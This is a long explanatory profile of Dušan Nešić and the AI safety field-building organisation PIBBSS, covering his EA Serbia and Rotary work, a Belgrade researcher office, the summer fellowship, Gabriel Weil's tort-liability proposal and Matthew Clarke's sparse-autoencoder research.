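# Dušan D. Nešić and the building of interdisciplinary AI safety research at PIBBSS

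## Nešić's route into AI safety and what PIBBSS set out to do (2021–2022)

Dušan D. Nešić is a Serbian charity organiser and teacher of finance and economics who runs operations at PIBBSS, a non-profit that brings researchers from other sciences into AI safety. AI safety is research and policy work meant to prevent serious harm from advanced AI systems. Most of the research PIBBSS supports is in AI alignment, the part of AI safety concerned with making AI systems pursue what people intend. PIBBSS stands for Principles of Intelligent Behavior in Biological and Social Systems, and the organisation has since shortened its name to Principles of Intelligence. Nešić helps the field grow through training, events, offices and funding, which is known as field-building, and leaves the research to others.

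### From charities to AI safety

Nešić came to AI safety through charity work. In his profile on the EA Forum, the main discussion site of effective altruism (EA), he describes a long history in charities and a lasting frustration with their ineffectiveness. He writes that EA, a movement that tries to find and act on the ways of doing the most good, was exactly what he had been looking for. Part of his earlier work was in China, where he found developing charities extremely difficult. With no funds, he grew clubs there "from 0 to 100" and helped others to open in new cities and universities. He also lists work as an entrepreneur, consultant, corporate coach and public speaking trainer. Within EA, he most wanted to spread the message that the movement should reach out more to existing charities.

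His early posts reflect the same interest. The first, in June 2022, introduced EA readers to international charities outside the movement, and in October he announced the launch of EA Serbia, a national group. His first post with a title about AI safety came in January 2023, when he and Nora Ammann, a co-founder of PIBBSS, invited applications for its second summer fellowship.

In September 2022 Ammann advertised for a full-time project manager to run that second fellowship. The new manager would direct one to three people and learn the lessons of the first round from Ammann and her co-founder, who goes by TJ. They wanted someone in place by early October. In a 2024 funding proposal on the donation site Manifund, PIBBSS dates Nešić's leadership of its operations to that autumn, so he very probably filled this vacancy. The job called for an organiser, and the advertisement's outline of it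 did not require a record in alignment research.

According to the proposal, he had spent ten years running companies and non-governmental organisations, including EA Serbia and Rotary, the international network of service clubs. He was also studying for a PhD in finance on the design of financial institutions under transformative AI, meaning AI that could change society as much as the industrial revolution did. He had helped found the European Network for AI Safety (ENAIS) and sat on its board, and he was a trustee of CEEALAR, a charity in Blackpool that houses people while they work on EA projects.

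Descriptions of Nešić's rank vary. He calls himself a professor of finance and economics, while PIBBSS mentioned only "academic teaching experience". His forum profile lists him as Director of Operations. In one comment he answered a question about donations as "ED of Operations", presumably short for executive director, and the proposal lists him and Lucas Teixeira as the two-person executive team, with Teixeira in charge of research. These titles are compatible, since Ammann directed PIBBSS until spring 2024 and Nešić and Teixeira shared the leadership from that summer, with Nešić as the executive director responsible for operations. Director of Operations is the latest title he has used publicly.

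### What PIBBSS was when he joined

Ammann and TJ founded PIBBSS in 2021. Ammann's background was in political theory, complex systems and the philosophy of science, and she had earlier worked with the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford. They thought that intelligent behaviour already exists outside computers, in brains, evolving populations, markets and legal systems, and that the people who study it there might know something useful for making AI safe. In *PIBBSS*, a short definition written for the discussion site LessWrong, Ammann (2022) gave the aim as "facilitating knowledge transfer towards AI alignment" from the study of natural systems.

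Ammann's call for applicants, *Announcing the PIBBSS Summer Research Fellowship*, described a program of 10 to 12 weeks in the summer of 2022. Each fellow would work on a project connecting their own field to AI safety, with an experienced alignment researcher as mentor. The fields she named included evolutionary biology, ecology, neuroscience, linguistics, political economy, legal theory, statistical mechanics and media studies. Twenty fellows took part. This was the only time PIBBSS had run its main program before Nešić arrived that autumn.

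Before that first call, Ammann had worked out a fairly definite meaning for "knowledge transfer" in EA Forum posts. She divided it into "domain scanning" and "epistemic translation". Domain scanning is a selective search through other disciplines for insights, concepts or methods that bear on a given problem. Epistemic translation means understanding the borrowed idea, working out where it matters, and restating it so that the receiving field can use it. Her example was a computer scientist who knows that philosophers have argued about justice for centuries but can't build any of their ideas into a system, because nobody has put the relevant ones into mathematical form. She thought that the need for this kind of formalisation was the main obstacle between technical and non-technical fields, and that almost no one was funding the work.

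Ammann's list of candidate fields included evolutionary biology and the study of institutions. Evolutionary biologists study how an environment shapes the organisms in it, which might bear on how training environments shape AI systems. Researchers who study institutions know about delegation and about rules that hold up under pressure. Ammann marked several of her suggestions as speculative and admitted that the list leaned towards subjects she happened to have come across.

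### The case for bringing in other disciplines

The fullest statements of the argument came later, in the 2024 funding proposal and in Ammann and Nešić (2024), *Retrospective: PIBBSS Fellowship 2023*. In 2021, PIBBSS aimed only to transfer knowledge. By 2024, it had built on that aim and had the more ambitious goal of a new interdisciplinary science of AI.

Engineers who build physical structures can usually deduce from established theory whether a design is safe. According to PIBBSS, AI developers have no mature science that lets them do the same. *We have no science of safe AI*, a report by Janků, Reddel and colleagues for a separate organization, the International Center for Future Generations, shares this premise. PIBBSS saw two ways to make AI systems safe by design. Developers could constrain a system from the top down, so that it can act only in ways they have specified as safe, or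 scientists could work from the bottom up, until they understand AI systems well enough to predict how one will behave in training and in use. PIBBSS pursued the bottom-up approach.

It illustrated the goal with bridge building, a craft that became a science. People first built bridges by trial and error, and many collapsed. A couple of hundred years later, civil engineers can state that a given bridge has less than a one-in-a-billion chance of collapse under loads below three tonnes. PIBBSS is after this kind of knowledge, in which a theory supports a stated probability of failure under stated conditions.

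The bridge comparison is much weaker as a reason to expect success in the time available. PIBBSS put significant credence on general superintelligent AI arriving within about 3 to 15 years. Bridge-builders had needed two centuries, and PIBBSS's only answer was that AI has to get there faster. Those builders also learned a good deal from bridges that fell down, whereas PIBBSS wanted assurance that would hold on the first critical try. A load of three tonnes is easy to measure, but there is no agreed equivalent for everything that users might ask of an AI system. The history of bridges also gives little support to the interdisciplinary part of the case, since most of the theory came from mechanics and the study of materials, which are close to engineering.

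PIBBSS compared AI safety to vaccine safety, which drew on immunology, microbiology and epidemiology together. AI, it argued, likewise has effects that no single discipline covers, from the psychology of people who hand their thinking to machines to the economics of automated labour and the politics that follows. This is a persuasive reason to combine fields, but the three vaccine sciences all study infectious disease directly, covering the germ, the body's response to it and its spread through a population. A neuroscientist who turns to AI has studied brains, and has to show that what holds for them also holds for artificial networks. The history of vaccines also counts against the view that safety must wait for theory. Edward Jenner vaccinated against smallpox in 1796, long before immunology existed, and regulators still rely on clinical trials to establish that a vaccine is safe.

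PIBBSS's approach depends on whether other disciplines have methods that carry over to AI safety. Ammann and Nešić wrote that many areas of expertise beyond computer science had "useful (if not critical)" contributions to make. The answer seems to differ by field. Law applies to AI directly, because courts can hold an AI company liable as they can any other company. Gabriel Weil, a law professor and 2023 fellow, used his fellowship to work on this kind of liability. The natural sciences mostly apply by analogy, and the evidence for them is mixed. One 2023 fellow, whose comments Ammann and Nešić published anonymously, came away thinking that some regularities of biological neural networks might also exist in artificial ones. But the fellow also learned that methods from computational neuroscience do not transfer one-to-one, and that some might yield nothing useful for interpretability, the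 study of what goes on inside AI models. This is a single testimonial from the program's own survey, but it is believable that such transfer starts with a promising parallel and then requires a lot of checking.

Ammann had seen the danger early, writing that interdisciplinary work can be only as good as the researcher's judgment of what is relevant and the community's ability to catch errors. She thought the risk worth taking in a young field. Researchers in an established science mostly work inside a framework they no longer notice, as economists do when they assume rational agents and markets in equilibrium. AI safety had not settled on a framework, and settling too early could lock in a poor one. That is a good reason to try several approaches, though it gives little help in choosing among them.

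Finally, Ammann and Nešić wrote that, to the best of their knowledge, no other program specifically aimed to give people from these fields an entry point into technical AI safety research. Ryan Kidd of MATS, a larger mentorship program for AI safety researchers, largely supported this in a comment on PIBBSS's proposal, which he helped to fund. He wrote that MATS chose participants to suit the preferences of established mentors, while PIBBSS had a decent record of recruiting experienced academics from outside computer science.

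Ammann argued that academic incentives would produce this gap even if filling it were valuable. Scholars take less risk by staying with topics their colleagues already find interesting than by moving into an unfamiliar literature, and the separation between disciplines makes it hard for them to be understood outside their own. If she is right, the scarcity of such work is only weak evidence that there is little to gain from it, and the way to find out is to pay some capable people to try it. This is a good argument for an experiment, but the stronger claim that AI cannot be made safe without these disciplines would need results to support it.

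### Research, talent and events

By 2024 PIBBSS grouped its activities by what each was meant to diversify. The affiliateship, which pays and supports established researchers for six months or more, was meant to widen the range of research the field pursues. The fellowship and "horizon scanning", a search for promising research agendas and for academics who might take them up, were meant to widen the pool of people. Workshops, retreats, a speaker series and reading groups were for building connections between disciplines. The proposal listed some of the costs for donors: roughly $30,000 for one additional fellow for three months, $50,000 for an affiliate for six months, and $20,000 for a month of horizon scanning.

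Most of this came after Nešić arrived. In 2022 PIBBSS was in practice a summer fellowship with talks and a reading group, and the first affiliates didn't start until January 2024. The fellowship has continued. *Apply to the Inaugural PIBBSS Winter Research Fellowship*, a call from 2026, reports more than 73 alumni since 2022 and still invites researchers whose subjects relate to "complex and intelligent behavior".

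### Nešić's own views and the organisation's

Nešić has written less about his own views on AI safety than his list of publications suggests. Of the 16 entries on the EA Forum under his name up to December 2025, eight are announcements or retrospectives about PIBBSS, and four announce EA Serbia or an AI safety office in Belgrade. Only two are conventional essays, both on what EA could learn from older charities. The other two are a thread of short notes and "Introducing 'Bribe Well'", which he posted on April Fools' Day 2024 and which received more votes than any other entry.

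Bylines are also an unreliable guide. The list credits the 2023 retrospective to Nešić alone, but the retrospective opens with "we (Nora and Dusan)" and draws on an internal report the two had produced. The funding proposal has no individual signature. The case for interdisciplinary research is therefore best read as PIBBSS's position, which Ammann first developed and Nešić endorsed and helped present.

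Nešić gives his personal opinions mostly in comments, where he tends to distinguish them from PIBBSS's positions. He answered the question about donations "on behalf of PIBBSS". Elsewhere he passed on a mentor's remark that alignment needs more philosophers working on foundational issues, rather than more prosaic researchers, who study present machine-learning systems with present methods. He added that he currently believed this, and that even if advanced AI arrives soon, "we need to figure out some philosophy FAST". On this point he leans further towards philosophy than PIBBSS, the organisation he helps to run. In its proposal, PIBBSS criticised the research culture around prosaic work but agreed with prosaic researchers that experiments on present-day models should lead the way.

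## Organising in Serbia and his views from outside the main AI centres (2022–2026)

### Learning from older charities

Both of Nešić's essays on the EA Forum draw on his years in Rotary. By June 2022, when he introduced EA readers to Rotary, Lions, Kiwanis and similar organisations, he had spent close to a decade in Rotary, mainly in Rotaract, its branch for people aged 18 to 30. He mainly argued that charity volunteers are easier to win over to EA than business people, because they already want to do good and need only learn to do it more effectively. He thought a management consultant would know about efficiency but might not care about strangers. He based this on talks with former charity colleagues, who quickly saw the point of helping five children instead of three for the same money. He expected AI risk to take longer to explain.

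He also thought these organisations had a lot that EA lacked. They have millions of members in local clubs, which struggle to find speakers for their meetings. The Rotary Foundation has a fund of more than a billion dollars, so even a 1% improvement in how it spends the money would matter. Their members also know their own countries. His example was campaigns against child labour in ball-sewing, which can leave families poorer and push children into brick making if nobody asks the locals first.

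One commenter warned that charities would react badly to talk of "leveraging" their funds, and advised EA groups to offer money and expertise instead. Nešić agreed, but said that in his experience even gifts arouse suspicion. He had offered groups money and publicity in return for a logo on a banner, and they had fiercely resisted. The commenter also doubted that older charities could add much to EA's best-tested programs, which already distribute goods such as mosquito nets about as cheaply as anyone can. Nešić replied that there were plenty of other problems to fund.

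By August 2023 he was president of his local Rotary club, and he wrote about what EA organisers could copy from it. Rotary admits members by invitation and expects them to pay fees, attend meetings and work on projects, which lets members trust one another even as strangers. It also has clubs almost everywhere, so a member is usually nearby when there is a disaster or an important vote. If EA worked with Rotary, it might not have to build such a network itself. In his example, a club raises money to remove lead paint, a club in a richer country doubles the sum, and the Rotary Foundation doubles it again. Local members then supply contacts in business and government.

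Nešić wanted EA to copy only some of Rotary's practices. He thought Rotary spent too much on building its own community, gave too much weight to local needs, and rewarded visible projects over effective ones. He advised EA members who wanted quick results not to join. The commenters were friendly, and one recalled persuading a Rotaract club to give to the Against Malaria Foundation. When another asked about his influence as president, he said that he hoped to get Rotary to compare causes before choosing projects, and that the members he had spoken to were keen.

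His best evidence was Rotary's long campaign against polio, in which local members won the trust of communities that foreign vaccinators could not reach. This is good evidence that Rotary can achieve a goal it has adopted, but weaker evidence that an outsider can change which goals it adopts. Nešić promised to write about successful cooperation once there was some, but none of his later EA Forum posts does. He planned seven follow-up articles in 2022, and only the one on Rotary appeared.

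Nešić took a similar view of recruitment. In a comment from around the start of 2023, he called for a "stronger, more deliberate push (backed by funding)" to open professional groups and attract mid-career and late-career people. He wanted the same effort in countries where EA had no presence, and less emphasis on university groups. An experienced manager can take a senior job at once, which a student can't, but students are cheaper to reach and freer to change their career plans. The choice therefore depends on costs, for which he gave no figures.

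### Groups in Serbia and Europe

Nešić started EA Serbia with his partner, Tatiana K. Nesic Skuratova. They first planned a casual meeting and a discussion of *What We Owe the Future*, the philosopher William MacAskill's book about duties to future generations (*EA Serbia is now launching*, 2022). By the following summer the group had about 30 people. Roughly three wanted careers in AI safety research, and another three in AI policy.

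The group also set out to translate a standard introductory course on AI safety into Serbian, in a form that speakers of related languages could follow. On LessWrong, where he posts as DusanDNesic, he described giving talks on AI safety to audiences from students to politicians. He liked to tell them that "we GROW AI". The phrase puts ChatGPT in the same category as genetic engineering and drugs, and helps people see why its makers do not know how it works.

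Nešić was also involved in the European Network for AI Safety from the start. According to *Announcing the European Network for AI Safety (ENAIS)* (2023), the network's founders wanted to connect scattered researchers and local groups. They planned a membership database, help with finding funding and formal employers, and closer contact between researchers and policymakers over the EU's AI Act. Temporary volunteers ran it at first. Nešić's own part is hard to separate from that of the others, because the announcement is on his forum profile but was posted by Esben Kran, and it thanks nine other people by name. The network has since helped found local groups. In *Help us seed AI Safety Brussels*, Gergő asked for founders and funders for a group in Brussels, which had policy institutes working on AI safety but no community group with paid staff.

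### The Belgrade office

Nešić's largest project in Serbia was an office for visiting AI safety researchers. In *AI Safety Hub Serbia Soft Launch* (2023), he announced that an individual donor had paid for three months, from August to October. The office cost about €550 a month and had three rooms for 8 to 15 people, above a coffee shop with space for 20 more. He took the idea from CEEALAR, the Blackpool charity, and wanted to serve people who might struggle to get a British visa. Researchers could use the office for free, and citizens of countries such as Russia and China had priority. When it officially opened in October, the advertised rent for a full-time place was €150 a month, with subsidies for those who needed them.

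Nešić hoped to have about five people in the office at any time. Attendance stayed well below that, according to Belgrade AI Safety's *AI Safety Serbia Hub Office Space for Frugal AI Safety Researchers*, a funding page that carries the project's later name and his updates to donors. In the first months the office had one regular user, soon joined by a second, and he called the lack of further sign-ups "underwhelming". By mid-2024 a researcher from Timaeus, an AI safety research group, had stayed for a week. Another researcher had worked there for about two months before joining the PIBBSS fellowship, and a third had used the office while applying to MATS and was being considered for a job at Timaeus. A team drafting a Serbian AI safety law met there about once a month. Two planned events and another visit did not happen.

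The office was cheap enough that a few successes would justify the expense. A year's rent came to about €6,600, roughly a third of the $20,000 that Nešić quoted in a forum comment for one additional PIBBSS fellow for three months, and the 2024 funding proposal put the cost of a fellow even higher. But the researchers who went on to other programs might well have done so anyway, and Nešić did not claim otherwise. He also reported that academics and politicians took him more seriously once he had a physical office to offer, which he had not expected. There is no independent evidence for this, though it is plausible in a country where almost nobody had heard of the field.

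The office was mainly short of labour. Nešić had a full-time job and two board positions, and one other volunteer gave the office a few hours a month. By mid-2024 the rent money had run out and he was making up the shortfall himself. The EA Infrastructure Fund had paid for other EA Serbia work but not for the office. Austin Chen, who had approved the project for Manifund, gave another $1,100, but he worried that small donations would keep the office open without making it busy enough to be valuable, since people use a shared office largely to meet one another. Nešić said he had thought the same. He asked for a half-time manager and planned a month of hackathons and shared work for 20 to 30 people in spring 2025.

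The office seems to have stayed open into 2025. In comments that probably date from that year, Nešić was still advising foreign visitors on visas and on cheap hostels within walking distance. Manifund recorded a $5,000 donation to the project around the end of 2024, enough for about eight months' rent. It recorded a withdrawal of $7,173 from the same account roughly a year later. The project's funding page has had no update since 2024, and it is unclear whether the office still operates.

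### Retreats that attendees pay for

Retreats were easier for volunteers to run. In August 2024 EA Serbia and EA Hungary took 17 people from six countries to a rural venue near Subotica, close to the Hungarian border. Each person spent between €150 and €200, which covered two nights, five meals, snacks and transport. Attendees proposed and voted on sessions during the retreat, so the organisers had little to prepare. In a survey afterwards, everyone was likely to recommend the retreat, and the main request was for a longer one. This is a good result, although people who chose to pay for the weekend were already likely to enjoy it.

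Nešić had spent ten years in organisations where members mostly paid for their own retreats, and he found it a "culture shock" that EA funded them. He thought groups in other regions could easily copy the Subotica model, but that large conferences should still offer free tickets and help with food and travel, because they would otherwise lose people who cannot afford to come. At a small event the organisers can see who needs help, and in Subotica some better-off attendees paid part of others' costs. He later mentioned plans for another retreat there in August.

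### Visas, wages and the pull of the Bay Area

In a comment on the EA Forum copy of *AI Safety Hub Serbia Soft Launch*, a visitor called Belgrade one of the most underrated places she had been. Nešić replied that visas were the main reason for choosing Serbia, since Budapest, Prague and Lisbon are out of reach for many people with weaker passports. To attend an EA Global conference, he had himself had to give up his passport for one to two months and pay up to half an average Serbian salary for the visa.

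Serbia admits most Western visitors for three months in every six. By Nešić's account, Russian and Chinese citizens can stay for 30 days at a time, and can renew this as often as they like by leaving and re-entering, which takes about three hours and costs about €25. A residence permit costs about €500 to arrange, plus €300 a month in tax. He also saw the office as a refuge in case of political upheaval, and thought it could have been a meeting point for Russian and Ukrainian researchers in 2022.

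When the office opened, a reader asked what Nešić meant by "visa-free work privileges", since the published visa rules covered entry and did not mention work. Nešić explained the monthly border crossings and said people could work and hold a bank account that way, but he cited no rule on employment. The uncertainty may matter little to a visiting researcher with a foreign grant, but an organisation that wanted to base staff in Belgrade would need a firmer answer.

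Nešić also pointed to low wages. In a 2023 LessWrong comment, posting as DusanDNesic, he estimated that $150,000 a year could employ three top professors from Eastern European universities full-time, "and be happy about it". One commenter replied that any top professor who asked for $50,000 a year to work on AI safety would get it immediately, and that the problem was that such people did not apply. Newcomers to the field would also need someone to supervise them. Another commenter said that good researchers compare a salary with their other offers as well as with the local cost of living. Nešić answered that comparable offers are rare in Eastern Europe, and that people there who would make good researchers did not know about the problem or the pay. If he is right, the translated course and the public talks address the shortage more directly than cheap desks do.

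Nešić, who lives in Belgrade, wrote in 2025 or later that the pull of the San Francisco Bay Area was "incredibly high". He goes there two or three times a year, and each visit seems to get him months' worth of "unstuck", but it also makes him feel more keenly what he is missing. He was commenting on *Moving to a hub, getting older, and heading home*, an essay by Elliot, an Australian who left London to be near his family. Elliot thought that the benefits of living in a hub drop off quickly after the first 6 to 12 months, which would favour long visits over a permanent move. But he also found that the value of chance conversations mostly faded once he left.

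Nešić thought Elliot had overlooked another benefit, which is that family and distance protect people from burnout. Someone whose friends, income and home all depend on EA can't stop working without fear of losing everything. This is one man's experience, though it fits his view that EA should recruit people with established lives. In July 2026, *most EAs should probably not be living in high cost-of-living (HCOL) areas* (matthes, 2026) described a growing push to move to the Bay, even in animal welfare. The essay's case against moving is close to Nešić's case for Belgrade, since people who spend less on housing can give more away and take more risks in their careers.

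### China and the countries that import AI

Nešić had worked in China, and in late 2024 he wrote a long LessWrong comment, which he labelled "somewhat informed speculation", on whether the country's economic troubles changed the risk from artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, had warned of a race for AGI, and Nešić thought China was less of a threat than Aschenbrenner did. He argued that to reach AGI first, China would need more centralised computing power than other countries, open models close to the frontier, and a government that wanted AGI. He thought that China was short of computing power, that its models lagged, and that its leaders seemed inclined to avoid AGI.

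He thought the recession made a Chinese lead even less likely, though only slightly. The state would probably respond by building bridges, dams and power stations, and enormous computing clusters would have to rely on overpriced smuggled chips. The large exception was that China could commandeer private companies and put vast resources into catching up if the United States seemed to be racing ahead and profiting from it. He also feared that a weak economy would make war more likely, and said he would not want to live in a country bordering China in the next ten years.

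The Carnegie Endowment (2026), an American think tank, later reported that the United States had almost three-quarters of the world's advanced AI computing clusters in May 2025, which supports his view of the shortage. But it also described China as mobilising to close the gap. This counts against his guess that clusters would not be a priority, although it is close to what he expected if America raced ahead.

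In his other comment on national fortunes, from 2025 or later, Nešić argued that countries that buy AI from abroad will lose out to those in the supply chain, such as the United States, Taiwan and the Netherlands. Even if AI replaces no workers and only makes them more productive, he argued, an importing country must still buy it to keep up, and so pays a fee abroad for each worker. He allowed that this might not matter much if free open models stay competitive or better algorithms reduce the need for computing power.

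Others expect poorer countries to fall behind for other reasons. Under Development, a publication on global poverty, argued that they stand to gain less from AI than rich countries, even though mobile phones had let many of them skip landlines. The philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving published a simple model in which developing countries adopt AI some years late. When the leading economies grow faster, the same delay produces a larger gap in income. For example, a country ten years behind a leader growing at 2% a year is about 18% poorer, but at 10% growth it is about 61% poorer. Nešić's fees would add to this gap, and they could harm a country even if it adopted AI without delay.

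Serbia has been trying to build its own AI capacity. In May 2026 the University of Belgrade's School of Electrical Engineering announced a project to give Serbian researchers, companies and public bodies better access to AI computing through a European network (*Project SAIFA Serbian Artificial Intelligence Factory Antenna Launched*). In Expo 2027 Belgrade's *AI for Good Impact Europe to Be Held in Belgrade*, the government official Mihailo Jovanović cited national supercomputers and a Serbian language model as signs that the country was becoming a creator of technology as well as a user. Such projects could reduce what Serbia pays for foreign AI, but to gain in the way Nešić described, it would also have to sell computing power or AI services abroad.

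## Running the summer fellowship (2023–2026)

### From application to symposium

The PIBBSS Fellowship has kept roughly the same format since Nešić began running it. Under the process PIBBSS described for its 2026 winter round, researchers apply with a CV and a short personal statement, and they don't need a project in mind. Over three stages of interviews, applicants develop a proposal and PIBBSS looks for a mentor to suit it. The fellowship lasts about three months, starting with a retreat of several days and ending with a symposium where fellows present their work.

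Fellows pay nothing to take part. In 2025 PIBBSS offered them $3,000 a month, plus $1,000 a month for housing if they had to move. The work is full-time, so anyone with a job has to arrange leave.

Nešić and Ammann ran the 2023 round with some outside help, together doing the work of about one and a half full-time staff. They took 18 fellows and 11 mentors. Most mentors had one fellow and some had two. A handful of fellows worked without a mentor. The organisers allowed this only if they liked the research direction and had good evidence that the fellow could work alone. They thought this went well, and it is useful in a field short of mentors.

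The fellows worked from home for the first half of the summer, while reading groups designed by TJ introduced them to the main issues in AI risk. They then spent six weeks in a shared office in Prague, with accommodation provided, which was new that year. Also new were three written reports from each fellow, at the start, middle and end. The reports covered the research goal, the plan and how the work might reduce risk. They also included a "pre-mortem", in which the writer imagines that the project has failed and works out why. The round ended with a second retreat and the symposium, which had about 170 visitors.

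The fellows' projects varied widely. Matthew Lutz, who had studied predatory army ants, tested whether groups of language models gain abilities that a single, more powerful model lacks. Ninell Oldenburg built simulated agents that work out a population's rules by watching who follows them and who breaks them. Most fellows drew on the study of natural systems, and fewer on that of societies.

Ammann and Nešić were much more excited about the research than they had been in 2022, and gave some of the credit to the reports. But the fellows also had about three more years of research experience on average, which would probably have improved the work anyway, so it is hard to tell how much the reports helped.

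### The move to London

In 2024 PIBBSS moved the fellowship to LISA, a shared office for AI safety researchers in London.

| | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Fellows | 18 | 12, one of them part-time |
| Time together | Six weeks in Prague | Three months in London |
| Management | Ammann and Nešić | A dedicated program director, Clem von Stengel |
| Closing retreat | Yes | No, for lack of money |
| Research | Mostly drawn from the study of natural systems | More work on present machine-learning systems |

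The fellows liked the office, the meals and the company of other people working on AI safety. Several also valued the extra events that von Stengel organised with researchers in London. In the retrospective that Nešić posted that December, PIBBSS admitted that it had underestimated the value of the closing retreat, which gave a program a clean ending. Fellows and mentors also wanted a closer-knit group, more technical help with experiments and more support after the fellowship. The wish for a closer-knit group is a little surprising, because the fellows had spent twice as long together as the previous year's group, but sharing an office was evidently no substitute for a retreat.

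Six of eight mentors rated the outcome of their project at 7 out of 10 or higher, and eight of nine said they were "pretty likely" or "somewhat likely" to want to mentor again. Most considered the mentoring more useful than their usual work. These are good results from busy people who could easily have declined to return. But if two more of the eight had given low ratings, only half would have rated their project 7 or higher, and mentors were judging projects they had helped to shape.

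Mentors' individual comments varied widely. In 2023, one mentor gave a fellow a 20% chance of surpassing everyone else in AI alignment. In 2024, another called a fellow's work "a 70th percentile paper" in its area of interpretability.

### Gabriel Weil and liability for AI disasters

Weil, the law professor in the 2023 group, taught tort law, which lets people sue for most kinds of harm other than a broken contract. He had also worked on climate policy, where a carbon tax makes polluters pay for the damage they do to others. In the AXRP podcast interview *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil* (2024), he argued that AI companies, like polluters, put people at risk who neither buy nor sell their products. If the companies had to pay for any harm, they would have a reason to take enough care, and the government would not need to know in advance which precautions work.

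In *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, a summary of his proposal, Weil identified two obstacles in American law. Victims usually have to prove that a company was negligent, which means naming a reasonable precaution that it failed to take. Withholding the system from release does not count as one under current law. Weil therefore wanted courts or legislatures to apply strict liability, which makes a company pay even if it was careful. American courts already do this for a few abnormally dangerous activities, such as blasting with explosives.

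The other obstacle is that the worst disasters leave nobody to sue, or a bill that no company could pay. Weil proposed charging companies for those risks early, through punitive damages after a smaller accident. In his example, a company releases a system that has a 0.01% chance of causing a million deaths and a 0.0001% chance of wiping out humanity. With eight billion people alive, those risks amount to 100 and 8,000 expected deaths. At $10 million a life, a figure the interviewer took from American regulators, the expected loss is about $81 billion. If the system then caused a minor accident that could have gone far worse, the court would add damages for that risk to the ordinary compensation.

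The damages would have to be even larger if such accidents were unlikely. A company that saw only a one in ten chance of a minor accident would need to face $810 billion in damages for the threat to match the risk. Weil's paper treated harms of up to a trillion dollars as insurable, but he told AXRP that current policies tend to cover at most about $10 billion. A company can't lose more than it has, so the threat would stop growing long before the risk did.

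Weil accepted a related objection from readers that his scheme would deter little if companies expected few small accidents before a large one. Companies might also learn to prevent the small accidents without reducing the larger danger. He proposed raising the damages when the measures that would have prevented the accident would also have reduced the risk of catastrophe. This would require estimating how closely the two risks are linked, and he asked technical researchers to help.

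Weil's ideas have since become part of a wider debate. In *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (2024), he replied to three scholars who saw liability mainly as a stopgap until proper regulation arrived. In *The Case for AI Liability* (2025), he opposed a proposed federal ban on state AI rules. He also endorsed a Rhode Island bill that would have made developers liable for harm to people who were not using their systems. The bill was milder than Weil's own proposal because a developer could avoid liability by showing that its system had met the standard of care for a human doing the same task. AI Frontiers' *We're Not Ready for AI Liability* still criticised it as a significant departure from the usual law of negligence.

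Legislators have moved slowly. Rhode Island representatives introduced another liability bill, *An Act Relating to Courts and Civil Procedure*, in February 2026, and a committee appears to have held it for further study a month later, according to the legislative tracker BillTrack50. A strict liability bill in New York, *NY A08833* (2025), was in committee in January 2026. In July, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with AI risk, published a model law, *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026). It rests on the same comparison with abnormally dangerous activities, but that legal doctrine is old and the institute may not have taken the idea from Weil. OpenAI backed a state bill to limit developers' liability for catastrophes, as Tech Newsday reported in *OpenAI supports state bill limiting liability for catastrophic AI harm*.

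Weil applied a body of law he already taught to a new kind of company, and his mentor, the AI researcher Alan Chan, helped him with the technical side. Weil had known about AI risk for more than a decade through EA and related communities, but he had thought of it as a technical problem with no obvious role for him. He told AXRP that he came to work on it through the fellowship. By February 2026 he was on the board of Principles of Intelligence, according to Harvard College (2026), so his more recent praise for the program is less independent.

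### Matthew Clarke and features that appear together

Clarke came to the 2024 fellowship from cancer research. According to his LessWrong profile, he had used computer models of biological networks to look for better combinations of breast cancer treatments, and later to predict resistance to radiotherapy. He described his move into AI as bringing his experience with genetic networks to neural networks.

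His project concerned sparse autoencoders, a tool for studying what happens inside a language model. As a model processes text, it produces long lists of numbers, called activations, in which many concepts overlap. A sparse autoencoder is a second, simpler network that learns to approximate the activations x as a sum of separate "features", f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + …, where each d is a fixed pattern of numbers and each f is the strength of one feature. For any word, nearly all the strengths are zero. Researchers can then label a feature, such as "Monday", by looking at the text that triggers it.

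Labelling features one at a time works best if they are independent. If two unrelated features each respond to 1% of words, they should respond together to about one word in 10,000. Clarke tested whether features were independent in GPT-2 Small, an early language model from OpenAI, and found groups that occurred together much more often than chance. Some groups covered the days of the week, and others tracked the position of a piece of text within a web address.

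It is less clear whether this matters for interpretability. In an October 2024 talk, *Features that Fire Together Wire Together*, Clarke reported that researchers could interpret only some of these groups by examining the features separately. His project page, *SAE Latent Co-occurrence*, concludes more reassuringly that the features remain largely interpretable on their own. It also attributes the effect mainly to small autoencoders, because the groups become smaller and rarer as autoencoders grow. PIBBSS told readers that the finding challenged basic assumptions about how autoencoders behave, but did not mention this limit.

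The limit may be less reassuring than it looks. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (2025) gives a simple example with three shapes and three colours. A small autoencoder learns six features, one for each shape and one for each colour, so "blue" and "square" appear together for every blue square. A larger one may learn nine features, one for each combination. The count then no longer includes these pairs, although the model may still be combining shape with colour.

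Other researchers have kept working on the problem. *PolySAE* (2026) introduced an autoencoder with explicit terms for interactions between features, so it can distinguish "Starbucks" from a chance meeting of "star" and "coffee". In October 2026, *Behavioral Compositionality of Sparse Autoencoder Representations* presented a test of whether the effects of individual features simply add up when researchers change several at once. Clarke's question was therefore still open two years later, though this is not evidence that his work influenced the others.

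Clarke has since published in both fields, including a paper on making AI models more capable without undoing their alignment and another on automatically building models of biological signalling. His background probably helped him see the features as a network, but counting how often they occur together requires no biology.

The anonymous neuroscientist from 2023 found that methods from neuroscience do not carry over one-to-one, but kept some of them. The fellow thought interpretability would need several approaches. One promising candidate was neural population geometry, which studies the joint activity of many neurons as a shape. This is a more modest version of the program's premise, in which ideas from biology have to compete with methods that AI researchers already use.

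### What became of the fellows

PIBBSS often cites its alumni's careers. Jan Kirchner moved from neuroscience to Anthropic, and Agustín Martinez Suñé, a 2024 fellow with a PhD in computer science, became a postdoctoral researcher at Oxford. Both credit the fellowship on the organisation's homepage, *Connecting scientists with an AI safety use-inspiration*.

In early 2026 the homepage also advertised "73 alumni placed in government, AI safety labs, and universities". That number probably includes nearly everyone who had taken part. The first three rounds had 20, 18 and 12 fellows, which matches the total of around 50 researchers in PIBBSS's call for 2025. A 2025 group of about 23 would bring the total to 73. The call for the winter round still gave the total as "over 73" in mid-2026, so the figure probably excludes that summer's fellows.

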